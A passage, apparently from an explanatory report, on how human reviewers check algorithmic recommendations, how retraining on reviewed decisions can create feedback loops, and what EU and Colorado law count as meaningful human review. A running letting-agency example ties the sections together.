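Whether participants caught a mistake depended much more on the kind of mistake than on the extra typing. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Only 21% accepted one suggestion that was right for a technical reason. Corrections from people without specialist knowledge may therefore be least reliable on the cases where a model most needs help.

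### Why sceptics did better

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes corrected the AI more often. They rejected correct suggestions more often, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Beck and colleagues didn't assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. The task also favoured sceptics, because most of the suggestions were wrong. Suppose a trusting reviewer catches 60% of a model's errors and rejects 15% of its correct outputs, while a sceptic catches 70% and rejects 25%. If four in seven outputs are wrong, the sceptic is slightly more accurate (72%, compared with 71%). If only one in ten is wrong, the trusting reviewer is clearly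 more accurate (83%, compared with 75%). An organisation that hired sceptics to check an accurate model could therefore make worse decisions.

### What a missing correction records

If a reviewer leaves a recommendation unchanged, they may have checked it and agreed. They may also have been in a hurry, or have disagreed but decided that correcting it wasn't worth the effort.

Suppose the letting agency's model makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and its clerk notices 70 of them. Each override requires a five-minute form, so the clerk lets 20 go on busy days and corrects only 50. If the clerk never reverses a correct recommendation, the agency's records show 950 cases without a correction. The model was right in 900 of these, the clerk missed an error in 30, and the clerk saw an error but left it in 20. If the agency then trains its next model on all 950 as examples of good decisions,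 50 of those examples will be wrong.

Many of the systems described earlier required extra work from people who disagreed with the model. Allegheny's hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk case, and Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation. If overrides fall after an organisation makes such a rule stricter, it can't conclude that its reviewers now agree with the model more.

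Recording how long people spend on each case may do little to identify wrong judgements. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each output is right and another supply the corrections, so that saying "wrong" takes no more work than saying "right". In the letting agency, the clerk could tick a box to dispute a recommendation and leave a colleague to fill in the form. A third option, "not checked", would let a hurried clerk avoid recording agreement with a recommendation they hadn't checked.

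### What repairing errors does to trust

Giving feedback can also change how the reviewer sees the model. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan asked 153 online workers to check a simulated system that drew boxes around human faces in photographs. Eighteen of the system's 90 answers were wrong.

All participants said whether each answer was right. Some also had to repair the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their repairs. After each round of 30 photographs, these participants waited 45 seconds while the system supposedly updated. The researchers had actually fixed its accuracy in advance. For some people it rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, for others it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%.

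Honeycutt and colleagues found that in all three versions of the system, people who corrected it trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who didn't. Those who made corrections noticed when the system improved, but the difference remained. The researchers had expected feedback to raise trust if the system then improved and lower it if it didn't. The effect on trust was fairly small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

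The researchers suggest that correcting the errors made them more memorable. A participant could confirm a right answer quickly, but had to stop and work on a wrong one. If so, a reviewer who spends most of the day correcting a model may come to underrate it, even if it is usually right. This effect resembles algorithm aversion, but people in the other group saw the same number of errors, so seeing the model fail can't alone explain the difference.

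### Obvious errors and matters of opinion

The 2020 experiment did not show whether people reacted to the work of making repairs or to the belief that the system was learning from them. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested these separately by adding one group that made repairs without being told that the system would learn, and another that only judged the answers but thought the system would learn. They kept accuracy at 80% throughout.

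They also ran two experiments with short texts from computer science and history textbooks. A program guessed the subject of each text and listed the five words that had influenced its guess most. One group of participants gave no feedback, a second corrected the guesses and rated the words, and a third did the same but also chose better words. The program was again right 80% of the time and did not learn from the feedback, although the people who gave it believed the program did.

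| Experiment | People | Did more detailed feedback lower trust? | Did it lower estimates of accuracy? | Estimates over the three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Yes | Yes | Depended on the version |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | No clear effect | Just short of significance | Fell |
| Texts, online workers, 2026 | 144 | No clear effect | No clear effect | Rose |
| Texts, students, 2026 | 94 | No clear effect | No clear effect | Rose |

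The new face experiment supports the 2020 result less than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who made repairs did think the system had got worse over time, more so than people who only judged its answers. Believing that the system was learning made no difference to any measure. The data for two of the four groups were reused from 2020, so this wasn't a fully independent test.

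Honeycutt and colleagues think the tasks had different effects because choosing the five most important words is more subjective than judging whether a face is in a box. Correcting a box draws attention to an obvious failure. People can reasonably disagree about which words matter most, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the program their own way of thinking.

That explanation fits the results, but no experiment varied subjectivity while keeping the task the same. The text program also explained its guesses, which the face detector didn't. Whether a text comes from a history book is as objective a question as whether a photograph contains a face, yet people who corrected the program's guesses trusted it about as much as people who gave no feedback. Changing a label is much quicker than redrawing a box, so the effort a correction takes may matter as well as how subjective it is.

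Screening involves both kinds of correction. A clerk who fixes a misread income is correcting an obvious error, while one who thinks an applicant deserves a chance is closer to expressing an opinion. None of these experiments tested whether people who trusted the system less would later override it more, and all of them required people to give feedback. People who can choose when to correct a model may react differently. Dietvorst and colleagues found that having a little control made people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm.

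### When a disagreement exposes the person's mistake

A correction is evidence about the person who makes it as well as about the model, as researchers have found when using language models to screen scientific papers. In a systematic review, researchers gather all the research on a question, often starting with thousands of search results. They read each title and abstract to decide which papers to examine in full.

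*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compared people's decisions with those of language models on more than 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews. The people and the models screened the papers separately. The researchers then looked for the cause of each of the 108 disagreements.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
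| Model misread the topic, its importance in the paper or a keyword | 67 |
| Unclear how broadly to interpret a term | 19 |
| Abstract left out necessary information | 13 |
| Person made a mistake | 5 |
| Researchers gave the model the wrong rule for combining criteria | 4 |

In one case, two researchers overlooked a paper about time pressure in a software team, which was the subject of their review, but both models found it. In other cases neither side was clearly wrong. One model excluded a study of Volvo Trucks because it classified the company as outside the software industry, whereas the researcher included any company that develops software. A clearer rule would have been more useful there than a correction to the model.

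The count of five human errors is uncertain, and the researchers considered one of them inconclusive. People reconsidered their decisions after reading the model's reasons, so a persuasive explanation could have led them to abandon a correct decision, or pride could have kept them from admitting a mistake.

Other studies suggest that people miss more than this. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, people found at most 77.5% of the papers that belonged in a review, from a test set of 800, while the best model result was 100%. But when the models screened a realistic set of nearly 120,000 search results, fewer than one in ten of the papers they accepted belonged. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an AI system reproduced 12 medical reviews and found a median of two eligible studies per review that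 the original authors had probably missed.

Human mistakes also make it harder to measure whether models are improving. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) found that eight newer models scored barely higher on average than seven older ones (0.365 compared with 0.347, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). But the models were scored against the original reviewers' decisions, so a model that correctly included a paper the reviewers had wrongly rejected would lose points.

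### Asking a judge who doesn't know who said what

A third person can settle a disagreement between a reviewer and the model, but knowing which answer came from the model can bias them. They may side with the reviewer because they distrust AI, or with the model because they have seen it do well. Blind adjudication hides the source of each answer. A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* used a blinded check of the original reviewers' work to establish the right answers for parts of its test.

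The letting agency could do the same with a random sample of its cases. A manager who hadn't worked on them would receive each application without the model's score, the clerk's decision or any explanation whose style might reveal its author. The manager would inspect the file, perhaps ring the last landlord, and decide independently before anyone compared that decision with the model's and the clerk's. The manager should also be able to answer that the agency's rules don't settle the case, so that an unclear rule doesn't count as anyone's mistake.

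Judging every case this way would cost too much, so the agency would use a sample. To estimate how often the model and the clerk are wrong, it needs a random sample, or at least needs to know how much more likely it was to pick some cases than others. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend studying the most borderline cases because they reveal unclear criteria, but a sample of only those cases would exaggerate both error rates.

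### Why cases of agreement need checking too

Many procedures recheck only the cases where screeners disagree. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery*, two investigators screened papers independently, a third resolved their disagreements, and the result became the standard for judging the models. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) used two language models that couldn't see each other's answers, and sent disagreements and unclear cases to a person. Neither procedure is likely to catch a mistake that both screeners make.

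*Beyond human gold standards* proposes accepting a decision without human review when enough models agree. Several combinations of models were more than 95% accurate on at least 85% of abstracts. But at 95% accuracy, 10,000 decisions accepted this way would include 500 errors.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks because they learn from much of the same text. Huotala and colleagues point out that high agreement could mean that the models are reliable or that they make the same mistakes. When the researchers rewrote the criteria for seven reviews to make them clearer, agreement between models rose slightly on average, but the share of correct decisions stayed at 56%.

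A reviewer who sees the model's recommendation before deciding is even less independent. An error that the reviewer follows becomes an agreement, so a check of overrides alone can never find it. Suppose the agency's clerk overrides 100 of 1,000 recommendations and follows the other 900. The manager judges a random sample of each without knowing which is which:

| | Cases | Sampled | Model wrong in the sample | Estimated model errors |
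|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk overrode | 100 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Clerk followed | 900 | 90 | 9 | 90 |

If the agency checked only the overrides, it would know of about 60 model errors, all corrected by the clerk. The second sample suggests that the clerk let another 90 through. The model was therefore wrong in about 150 cases, and the clerk caught 40% of its errors. The clerk also reversed about 40 of the 850 correct recommendations, or 5%. The accuracy condition requires these two rates, which imply that the overrides raised accuracy from 85% to 87%.

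The estimate of 90 is rough, because nine errors in a sample of 90 are consistent with about 50 to 160 errors among all the cases the clerk followed. If the model and the clerk were rarely wrong together, the agency would need a much larger sample to measure how often both were wrong.

The manager can also be wrong, and still won't know whether a rejected applicant would have paid the rent. A good override may look like a mistake if the clerk relied on information that isn't in the file. If an applicant's last landlord explained the missed payments over the phone, the clerk has to write that down and the manager has to see it. But a note about a phone call shows that a person worked on the case, so the agency may have to choose between hiding that from the manager and showing the manager all the evidence.

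## What happens when a model is retrained on reviewed decisions

If the letting agency skips the blind check, it may train its next model on the clerk's decisions as they stand. Whether the new model is better depends on what the agency recorded and how often the clerk simply followed the old model. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, where researchers know the right answers and can see what each round of retraining does.

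### Four kinds of feedback

| Feedback | Example | How the agency could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The clerk accepts an applicant | Train the next model to predict the clerk's decisions | Following looks the same as agreeing |
| Correction | The clerk changes a misread income from £1,800 to £2,800 | Fix the file and improve the software that reads forms | Exists only where someone noticed an error |
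| Stated reason | "The bank caused the missed payments" | Add a question to the form, or write a rule | May be vague, or not the real reason |
| Later outcome | The tenant pays for a year | Train the next model to predict payment | Arrives late, and never for rejected applicants |

A final decision is a poor substitute for an outcome because it reflects the agency's costs as well as the applicant's prospects. For example, those costs justify an 83% threshold, so the agency would be right to reject applicants who each have a 67% chance of paying. But if it trains a model on those rejections as examples of people who wouldn't pay, the model will predict that such applicants have almost no chance of paying.

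Final decisions can also mislead a model when they rest on information missing from its training data. If the clerk accepts an applicant because a landlord has explained the missed payments, the next model's training data includes the missed payments and the label "accept" but not the explanation, so the model may learn that missed payments don't matter. If the clerk also records the reason, the agency can add a field for the landlord's explanation, and the model can distinguish this applicant from others with the same payment history.

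### How reviewed labels hide the model's errors

Clerk A reversed 40 of the model's 100 errors and 45 of its 900 correct outputs. If the agency treats Clerk A's final decisions as correct labels, 105 of those labels will be wrong, five more than in the model's own outputs. The clerk left 60 of the model's errors in place and added 45 new ones.

The agency may also use these labels to measure the model's accuracy. The model's output matches Clerk A's decision in 915 of the 1,000 cases, so its accuracy appears to be 91.5% when it is 90%. The 60 errors that Clerk A followed count as correct answers. The table compares Clerk A with Clerk B, who reversed 70 errors and 15 correct outputs, and with a clerk who follows every recommendation.

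| | Clerk A | Clerk B | Clerk who always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reviewed labels | 105 | 45 | 100 |
| Model's apparent accuracy | 91.5% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Apparent accuracy of a perfect model | 89.5% | 95.5% | 90% |

The model's apparent accuracy is 100% minus the override rate, so anything that discourages overrides makes the model look more accurate. If the agency judged models by the labels of Clerk A, or of the clerk who always follows the model, it would prefer its present model to a perfect replacement.

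What the next model learns depends on the pattern of wrong labels as well as their number. Suppose all 100 of the model's errors concern applicants who are paid in cash, and nothing else in the files distinguishes the errors a clerk corrected from those the clerk left. Clerk A leaves 60 of the 100 labels wrong, so a new model that learns the most common answer will get all 100 wrong again, despite the 40 corrections. Clerk B leaves only 30 wrong, so the new model will get all 100 right. The correct outputs that either clerk reversed do less damage if they are scattered among many kinds of applicant, because correct labels on similar files outnumber them.

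### Clinical models retrained on their own false alarms

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death, doctors may stop trying to cure the patient and give only palliative care, which relieves symptoms. The patient may then die, and the prediction will look correct in the hospital's records.

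The researchers used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays between 1996 and 2019, in which about 10% of patients died. When the model raised a false alarm, they changed the patient's label from "survived" to "died" with a probability that represented the doctors' trust in the model. They then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

When doctors trusted the model completely, its false-alarm rate (the share of survivors it wrongly flagged) rose with each update. A model trained only on data up to 1997 did worse than one updated on the true outcomes, but better than one updated on the altered outcomes. A hospital that stops updating its model therefore loses accuracy as patients and treatments change, but it may lose more if it keeps updating.

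Adam and colleagues also varied doctors' trust in the model from 50% to 100%. The less doctors trusted it, the more slowly its false-alarm rate rose. How often the doctors raised false alarms themselves made little difference. In another version, doctors trusted the model less as its false-alarm rate increased. This helped with one type of model but not with another. The second model's false-alarm rate seemed to be falling because the researchers measured it on the original training data.

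AUC, a common measure of accuracy, stayed stable while false alarms increased. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, even though more of them scored above the threshold for an alarm.

The simulation describes a worst case, since doctors don't follow every alarm and a patient who receives the wrong care doesn't always die. In the main tests, the model began by flagging 20% of survivors. If doctors had trusted it fully, about 18 in every 100 patients would have received a false label of "died", compared with 10 who really died. The results show how such a loop can develop, but not how quickly one would develop in a real hospital.

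In a second set of simulations, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in data on incomes and credit risk. More complex models got worse faster when the false-alarm rate was high, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Frequent updates did extra harm if the model learned only from recent cases, but not if it also kept learning from its original training data.

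The researchers also tried to find and remove the wrong labels. On the income data, three methods detected randomly placed errors better than chance, but were less effective on errors that came from the model. On the credit data, none of the three detected the model's errors better than chance. An organisation may therefore be unable to clean its labels afterwards. On the hospital data, the crude method of discarding every new case that the model had flagged worked best, though it also discards correctly flagged cases.

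Adam and colleagues found some support for human review when they compared two ways of halving the number of false alarms that became labels. Correcting a random half of them protected the model better than raising its threshold. A higher threshold removes only borderline false alarms, while random corrections also remove some of the most confident ones. An organisation that can't check everything therefore has a reason to check some confident recommendations as well as doubtful ones.

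### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

A model's correct warnings can also distort its training data. If a warning leads doctors to save a patient, the records show a patient who looked likely to die but survived. A model retrained on those records may learn that similar patients are safe. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this a self-negating loop. They contrast it with a self-fulfilling loop, in which a prediction helps cause the outcome. For example, a lender might charge borrowers it rates as risky a higher interest rate, and the extra cost might make them default.

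Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the self-negating loop in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, also with intensive-care records. They assumed that 5% of the model's correct warnings saved a patient. After one retraining, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly cleared, fell from 44% to 27%. They also assumed that 1% of the patients it correctly cleared then died of neglect, and these deaths may explain part of the loss. In the published version, specificity fell by 9% to 39% in relative terms, according to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023).

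Data from a model in everyday use suggest a slower decline. CHARTwatch warns staff at a Toronto hospital when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) followed up 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and patients' records, then simulated retraining with rates based on the findings. The simulation closest to real conditions at the hospital assumed that about 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome. Each round of retraining on the affected records lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up.

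Colacci and colleagues found that retraining may work better without patients who triggered an alert and then stayed well, since nobody can tell whether the alert was wrong or staff prevented the problem. Vaid and colleagues tried similar remedies, which recovered only part of the lost performance. Either way, the hospital has to record which patients had an alert and what staff did about it. A letting agency would need the same kind of record if it asked risky tenants for a guarantor, because their good payment history might be due to the guarantor.

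### When the loop stays stable

Retraining on a model's own outputs doesn't always make it much worse. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out a limit on how far a model can drift. In each round, people label *m* new cases and the current model labels *k* more, and a new model then learns from everything collected so far. The researchers track one overall figure, such as the share of cases the model accepts. If each new model's figure differs from that of its training data by at most *δ*, and this gap doesn't grow as the data accumulate, the total drift never exceeds

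(*m* + *k*) / *m* × *δ*

Suppose the agency tracks the share of students it accepts, and each new model shifts this share by at most 3 percentage points. If people label half of the new cases independently, the total drift can't exceed 6 points, however many times the agency retrains. If they label a fifth, the limit is 15 points, and if they label none, there is no limit.

The size of *δ* depends on how a model handles uncertain cases. In the researchers' example, a set of photographs shows women who could be doctors or nurses, and two-thirds of them are nurses. A model that always gives the more likely answer will label them all nurses, and the next model will learn from data with almost no female doctors. If the model instead labels a random two-thirds as nurses and the rest as doctors, it will keep the proportions stable, though it will make more mistakes on individual photographs.

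Screening with a threshold works like the model that always gives the more likely answer. If two-thirds of a group of applicants would pay and the threshold is 50, the software recommends accepting all of them. If the clerk follows the recommendation and the agency treats those decisions as the truth, it will record everyone in the group as a good tenant. The agency can hardly solve this by rejecting a random third of them, so it needs labels from another source.

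Taori and Hashimoto tested their theory on image-recognition models. In one test, half of the pictures showed dogs, and models labelled 80% of the new pictures in each round. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The model had also become more accurate, because it had ten times as much data.

The other test used photographs of activities that the dataset associated mainly with women. About 70% of the people in these photographs were women, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as women, which made *δ* very large. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women reached 97% when models labelled 80% of the new pictures and 95% when they labelled half. A gap between a model's outputs and its training data is therefore an early warning of such an increase, and an organisation can measure it before any retraining.

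The limit applies to an overall figure, not to the number of errors. It also assumes that the model doesn't influence how people label their *m* cases. If a clerk sees the recommendation first and follows it, the resulting label is closer to another of the model's labels, even though it is recorded under a person's name.

### Rejected cases that never produce an outcome

The agency could avoid the clerk's mistakes by training only on whether tenants paid, but it would then learn nothing about the people it rejected. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) groups feedback loops by what a decision changes. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, may discourage similar people from applying or leave the applicant's business short of money. If it grants the loan, repayment raises the borrower's credit score, and a high interest rate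 makes default more likely. The decision also determines whether the bank sees an outcome it can add to its training data.

Retraining on outcomes tends to correct a model that is too optimistic about a group, but not one that is too pessimistic. Suppose that 10% of self-employed borrowers default, and that a bank lends to any group whose estimated default rate is below 20%. If three of its first ten self-employed borrowers happen to default, the model estimates their risk at 30%, so the bank stops lending to them and never gets the data that would correct the estimate. Now suppose that another group has a default rate of 30%, but none of its first ten borrowers defaults. The bank keeps lending to this group and soon sees enough defaults to correct the estimate.

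Overrides can break this loop, because when a loan officer reverses a refusal, the bank can find out whether an applicant the model rejected repays. But officers don't choose these borrowers at random. If they lend only to self-employed applicants who have a convincing explanation for their irregular income, perhaps 5% will default. A model retrained on these outcomes without the explanations may predict a 5% default rate for all self-employed applicants, and will then recommend approving too many of them.

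Fraud alerts create a similar problem when analysts investigate only the payments that a model flags. If the bank records every other payment as honest, it mislabels any fraud that the model missed, unless the customer reports it. Adam and colleagues cite a proof by Ensign and colleagues that if a city sends officers to each area in proportion to the crime they have already discovered there, it eventually sends them all to the area that began with slightly more crime. A bank that sends its analysts wherever they have found fraud before could likewise end up focusing them all on one group of payments.

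Pagan and colleagues note that this kind of loop disappears if the organisation adds the outcome of every case to its data, whatever it decided. Statistical methods like those in the bail research can estimate some missing outcomes, but only if some reviewers accepted similar cases.

### Turning corrections into checked rules

An organisation can also use corrections without retraining a model. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers doctors' questions about a table of 159 cancer drug trial records. Some questions are about facts that the table implies but doesn't contain, such as which type of drug a trial tested. The system works these out with short programs, which people can read and reuse. When an expert corrects an answer, the system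 can write a new program that applies the same rule to later questions.

The researchers provided corrections for 299 questions, from which the system produced 24 programs. On 1,201 other questions, the share of individual values the system got right rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. To check that it had learned rules and not just memorised answers, they repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%.

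Scores rose by more than one percentage point on 10 of 31 types of question and hardly changed on 20. The score for questions about dosing schedules rose from 21% to 93%. But for questions about one class of cancer drug, it fell from 100% to 6%, because the system reused a rule it had learned for a related type of question. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert should approve each rule before the system uses it.

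These corrections came from the reference answers, so the simulated expert caught every error and made none. Real reviewers miss some errors and introduce others, and a rule based on a wrong correction would repeat the mistake in every similar case. But a rule is easier to check than a retrained model. If the agency's clerk proposes counting housing benefit as income, a manager can see which of last year's decisions would change and check those files before approving the rule. This wouldn't work for a clerk's feeling that an applicant seems reliable, because nobody can write that down as a rule.

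### Learning where experts agree

Allegheny County's model predicts only removals from home, but hotline workers also care about dangers that don't lead to removal. De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, who had studied the county's faulty scores, address this problem with Jeanselme and other colleagues in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). They propose training a model on experts' decisions where the experts agree and on recorded outcomes everywhere else.

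Usually only one expert sees each case, so the method has to infer whether experts agree. It first trains a model to predict what an expert would decide. If the model gives a decision a probability of at least 95% for some kind of case, the experts probably agree about it, but they may not if one expert handled nearly all such cases. The method therefore estimates how much the prediction would change if each expert's decisions counted for slightly more, and excludes cases where the prediction depends on only a few experts.

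The researchers tested this in a simulation of an emergency department with 20 experts. The recorded outcome was whether a patient was admitted to hospital, but some patients who needed priority care were never admitted. A model trained only on admissions had an AUC of 0.80 for predicting who needed priority care. The combined method raised this to 0.86, even when the experts were usually wrong about the cases they disagreed on. A model that imitated all the experts' decisions had an AUC between 0.43 and 0.55.

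Agreement among experts is useful only if they are right. When all 20 simulated experts refused priority care to every woman, the combined method learned to do the same and its AUC fell to 0.60. When the bias was less uniform, its AUC stayed slightly above 0.80, whether half of the experts turned away every woman or all of them turned away 80% of the women who needed care. In the data from real hotline calls, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the method was significantly more precise for high-risk cases that the removal-based model missed. Those results can't show whether the workers shared a bias, because nobody knows the right answer for every call.

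The method could also help with selective labels, because when experts always reject a certain kind of case, their agreement provides a label where no outcome exists. But that agreement means less if the experts all saw the same model's score before deciding. An organisation that wants to learn from it should therefore use decisions that people made before the model was introduced or without seeing its output.

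### Learning to defer

Records of errors can also help decide which cases a person should see. In learning to defer, a model either makes a prediction or passes the case to a person, depending on which is more likely to be right. A simpler method sends a person any case where the model's confidence is low, regardless of whether the person would do better.

Suppose that the agency has checked its 1,000 applications and knows how often the model and the clerk are wrong when each works alone:

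| Applicants | Cases | Model's errors | Clerk's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 700 | 28 | 56 |
| Self-employed | 200 | 40 | 24 |
| No credit history | 100 | 32 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 115 |

The clerk makes more errors than the model overall but does better on self-employed applicants. If the agency sends only those 200 files to the clerk, total errors fall to 84. If it sends every file on which the model's prediction is uncertain, the clerk also reads 100 files from applicants with no credit history, and the total is 87.

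This calculation needs the right answer for each application. If the agency uses the clerk's final decisions as the right answers, the clerk's error count will be zero in every row, and the system will send every application to the clerk. Even real outcomes can lead to poor results if they leave out part of what matters. In the emergency-department simulation, an established method of learning to defer had an AUC of about 0.77, slightly worse than the model trained on admissions alone. The method scored the experts on how well they predicted admission, so it counted them as wrong when they gave priority to someone who needed care but not a hospital bed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the method was designed to predict the recorded outcome, not to solve this problem.

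Learning to defer doesn't necessarily stop a model from corrupting its own training data. Adam and colleagues note that the method is designed to find any case the model may get wrong, while in their hospital example only false alarms could create false labels. Error rates may also change once the clerk sees only the files the model passes on, so the agency would have to keep measuring them.

### Keeping some labels independent of the model

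The agency can get independent labels by asking the clerk to decide some randomly chosen applications before seeing the model's output. Adam and colleagues recommend recording clinicians' opinions before and immediately after they see a prediction, but only for a random fraction of patients, to avoid disrupting their work. The first opinion is a label the model hasn't influenced, and the change between the two shows how much the model influences clinicians.

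A small blind sample won't protect a model from drift if the agency mixes it with many decisions that merely follow the recommendation. If the clerk judges 50 of every 1,000 files blind and follows the model on the rest, Taori and Hashimoto's formula allows a drift of up to 20 times *δ*. The agency could give the blind labels more weight in training, or leave out decisions the clerk made without inspecting the file.

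To learn about the people it rejects, the agency could accept a few of them at random. This can be expensive. Suppose the model rejects 400 applicants, 70 of whom would have paid, and the agency accepts a random 40. About 7 will pay and 33 won't. If each bad tenant costs five units and each good tenant turned away costs one, the experiment costs a net 158 units, compared with 220 for all of the model's original errors. The agency could reduce the cost by accepting more applicants from just below the threshold and fewer from the bottom, as long as everyone has some chance of selection and it adjusts for the different chances afterwards. A bank could limit its losses by offering smaller loans.

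Random decisions are harder to justify in medicine or criminal justice, where a mistake can take away someone's life or freedom. Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would stop trusting a model that treated two similar patients differently, and that hospitals wouldn't accept it. But an organisation can sometimes randomise which cases it checks without randomising the decisions themselves. For example, a bank can ask its analysts to investigate a random sample of unflagged payments, which takes only the analysts' time.

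The agency also needs a test set that it never uses to train a model or choose a threshold. The labels should come from blind judgements or real outcomes, and the agency should run the old and new models on the same cases. It should compare wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections at the threshold it uses, because AUC can stay the same while one kind of error grows. With only 500 test cases, a model with 92% accuracy gets about ten more cases right than one with 90%, a gap that could be due to chance. The agency must also keep adding new cases, since a test set from five years ago may not represent the people applying now.

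## What the law counts as real human review

Whether a clerk inspects a file or just clicks "accept" affects the accuracy of the decision and can determine which laws apply. Many rules on automated decisions cover only those made with little or no human involvement, so an organisation can escape them by adding a reviewer. If the reviewer follows every recommendation, applicants get the same decisions as before but lose the rules' protection.

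The researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation" in 2019, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). Lawmakers have tried to prevent it by defining what a reviewer must know, look at and be free to decide.

### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's examples include refusing an online credit application and rejecting job applicants without human intervention. Exceptions include decisions that the person consents to or that a contract requires. In those two cases, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

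Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends largely on whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators wrote in 2018 guidance that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A clerk who routinely applies the model's output without influencing the result doesn't count.

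The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank often couldn't explain how the agency had calculated the score.

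Under the judgment, what determines a decision matters more than who signs it. Suppose the letting agency buys its scores from a tenant-screening company and its clerk rejects nearly everyone below 50. The company may then be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though the clerk rejects each applicant. The Court didn't specify how often a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low, so the judgment gives less guidance on a clerk who departs from the score in, say, one case in five.

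The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen recruitment as the topic of its coordinated enforcement in 2027, so regulators may soon have to apply these tests to hiring.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. The article also explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, though. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, some recommendations swayed even participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them.

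These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, they would then apply from December 2027 at the latest.

### Colorado's presumption that a score mattered

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when a tool's output is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring people, ranking them or narrowing the options.

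The law excludes clerical uses and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. That exclusion may cover some of the AI interview summaries that recruiters described to Surati and colleagues, even though such summaries can influence a manager's decision.

If the law applies, the organisation must give people notice that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of turning someone down, it must also explain the part the tool played. The applicant can then ask it to correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a person reconsider the decision. That person must:

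- have the authority to change the decision
- have training in how to do the review
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- know what the tool is for, its limitations and the main factors behind its output
- not default to the output.

A thorough human review before the decision can therefore keep the tool outside the law. If the law does cover the tool, a rejected applicant can ask for a human review afterwards.

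The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) put forward two options for how an organisation could show that a tool had little influence. Under Standard 1, an output would count unless its effect was trivial. An employer could prove this by showing, for example, that the reviewer had recorded a judgement before seeing the output, had never seen it or had decided against it. Under Standard 2, an output wouldn't count if other information had played a significantly larger role. The employer would need evidence that the reviewer had independently analysed substantial other information and had the knowledge and authority to act on it.

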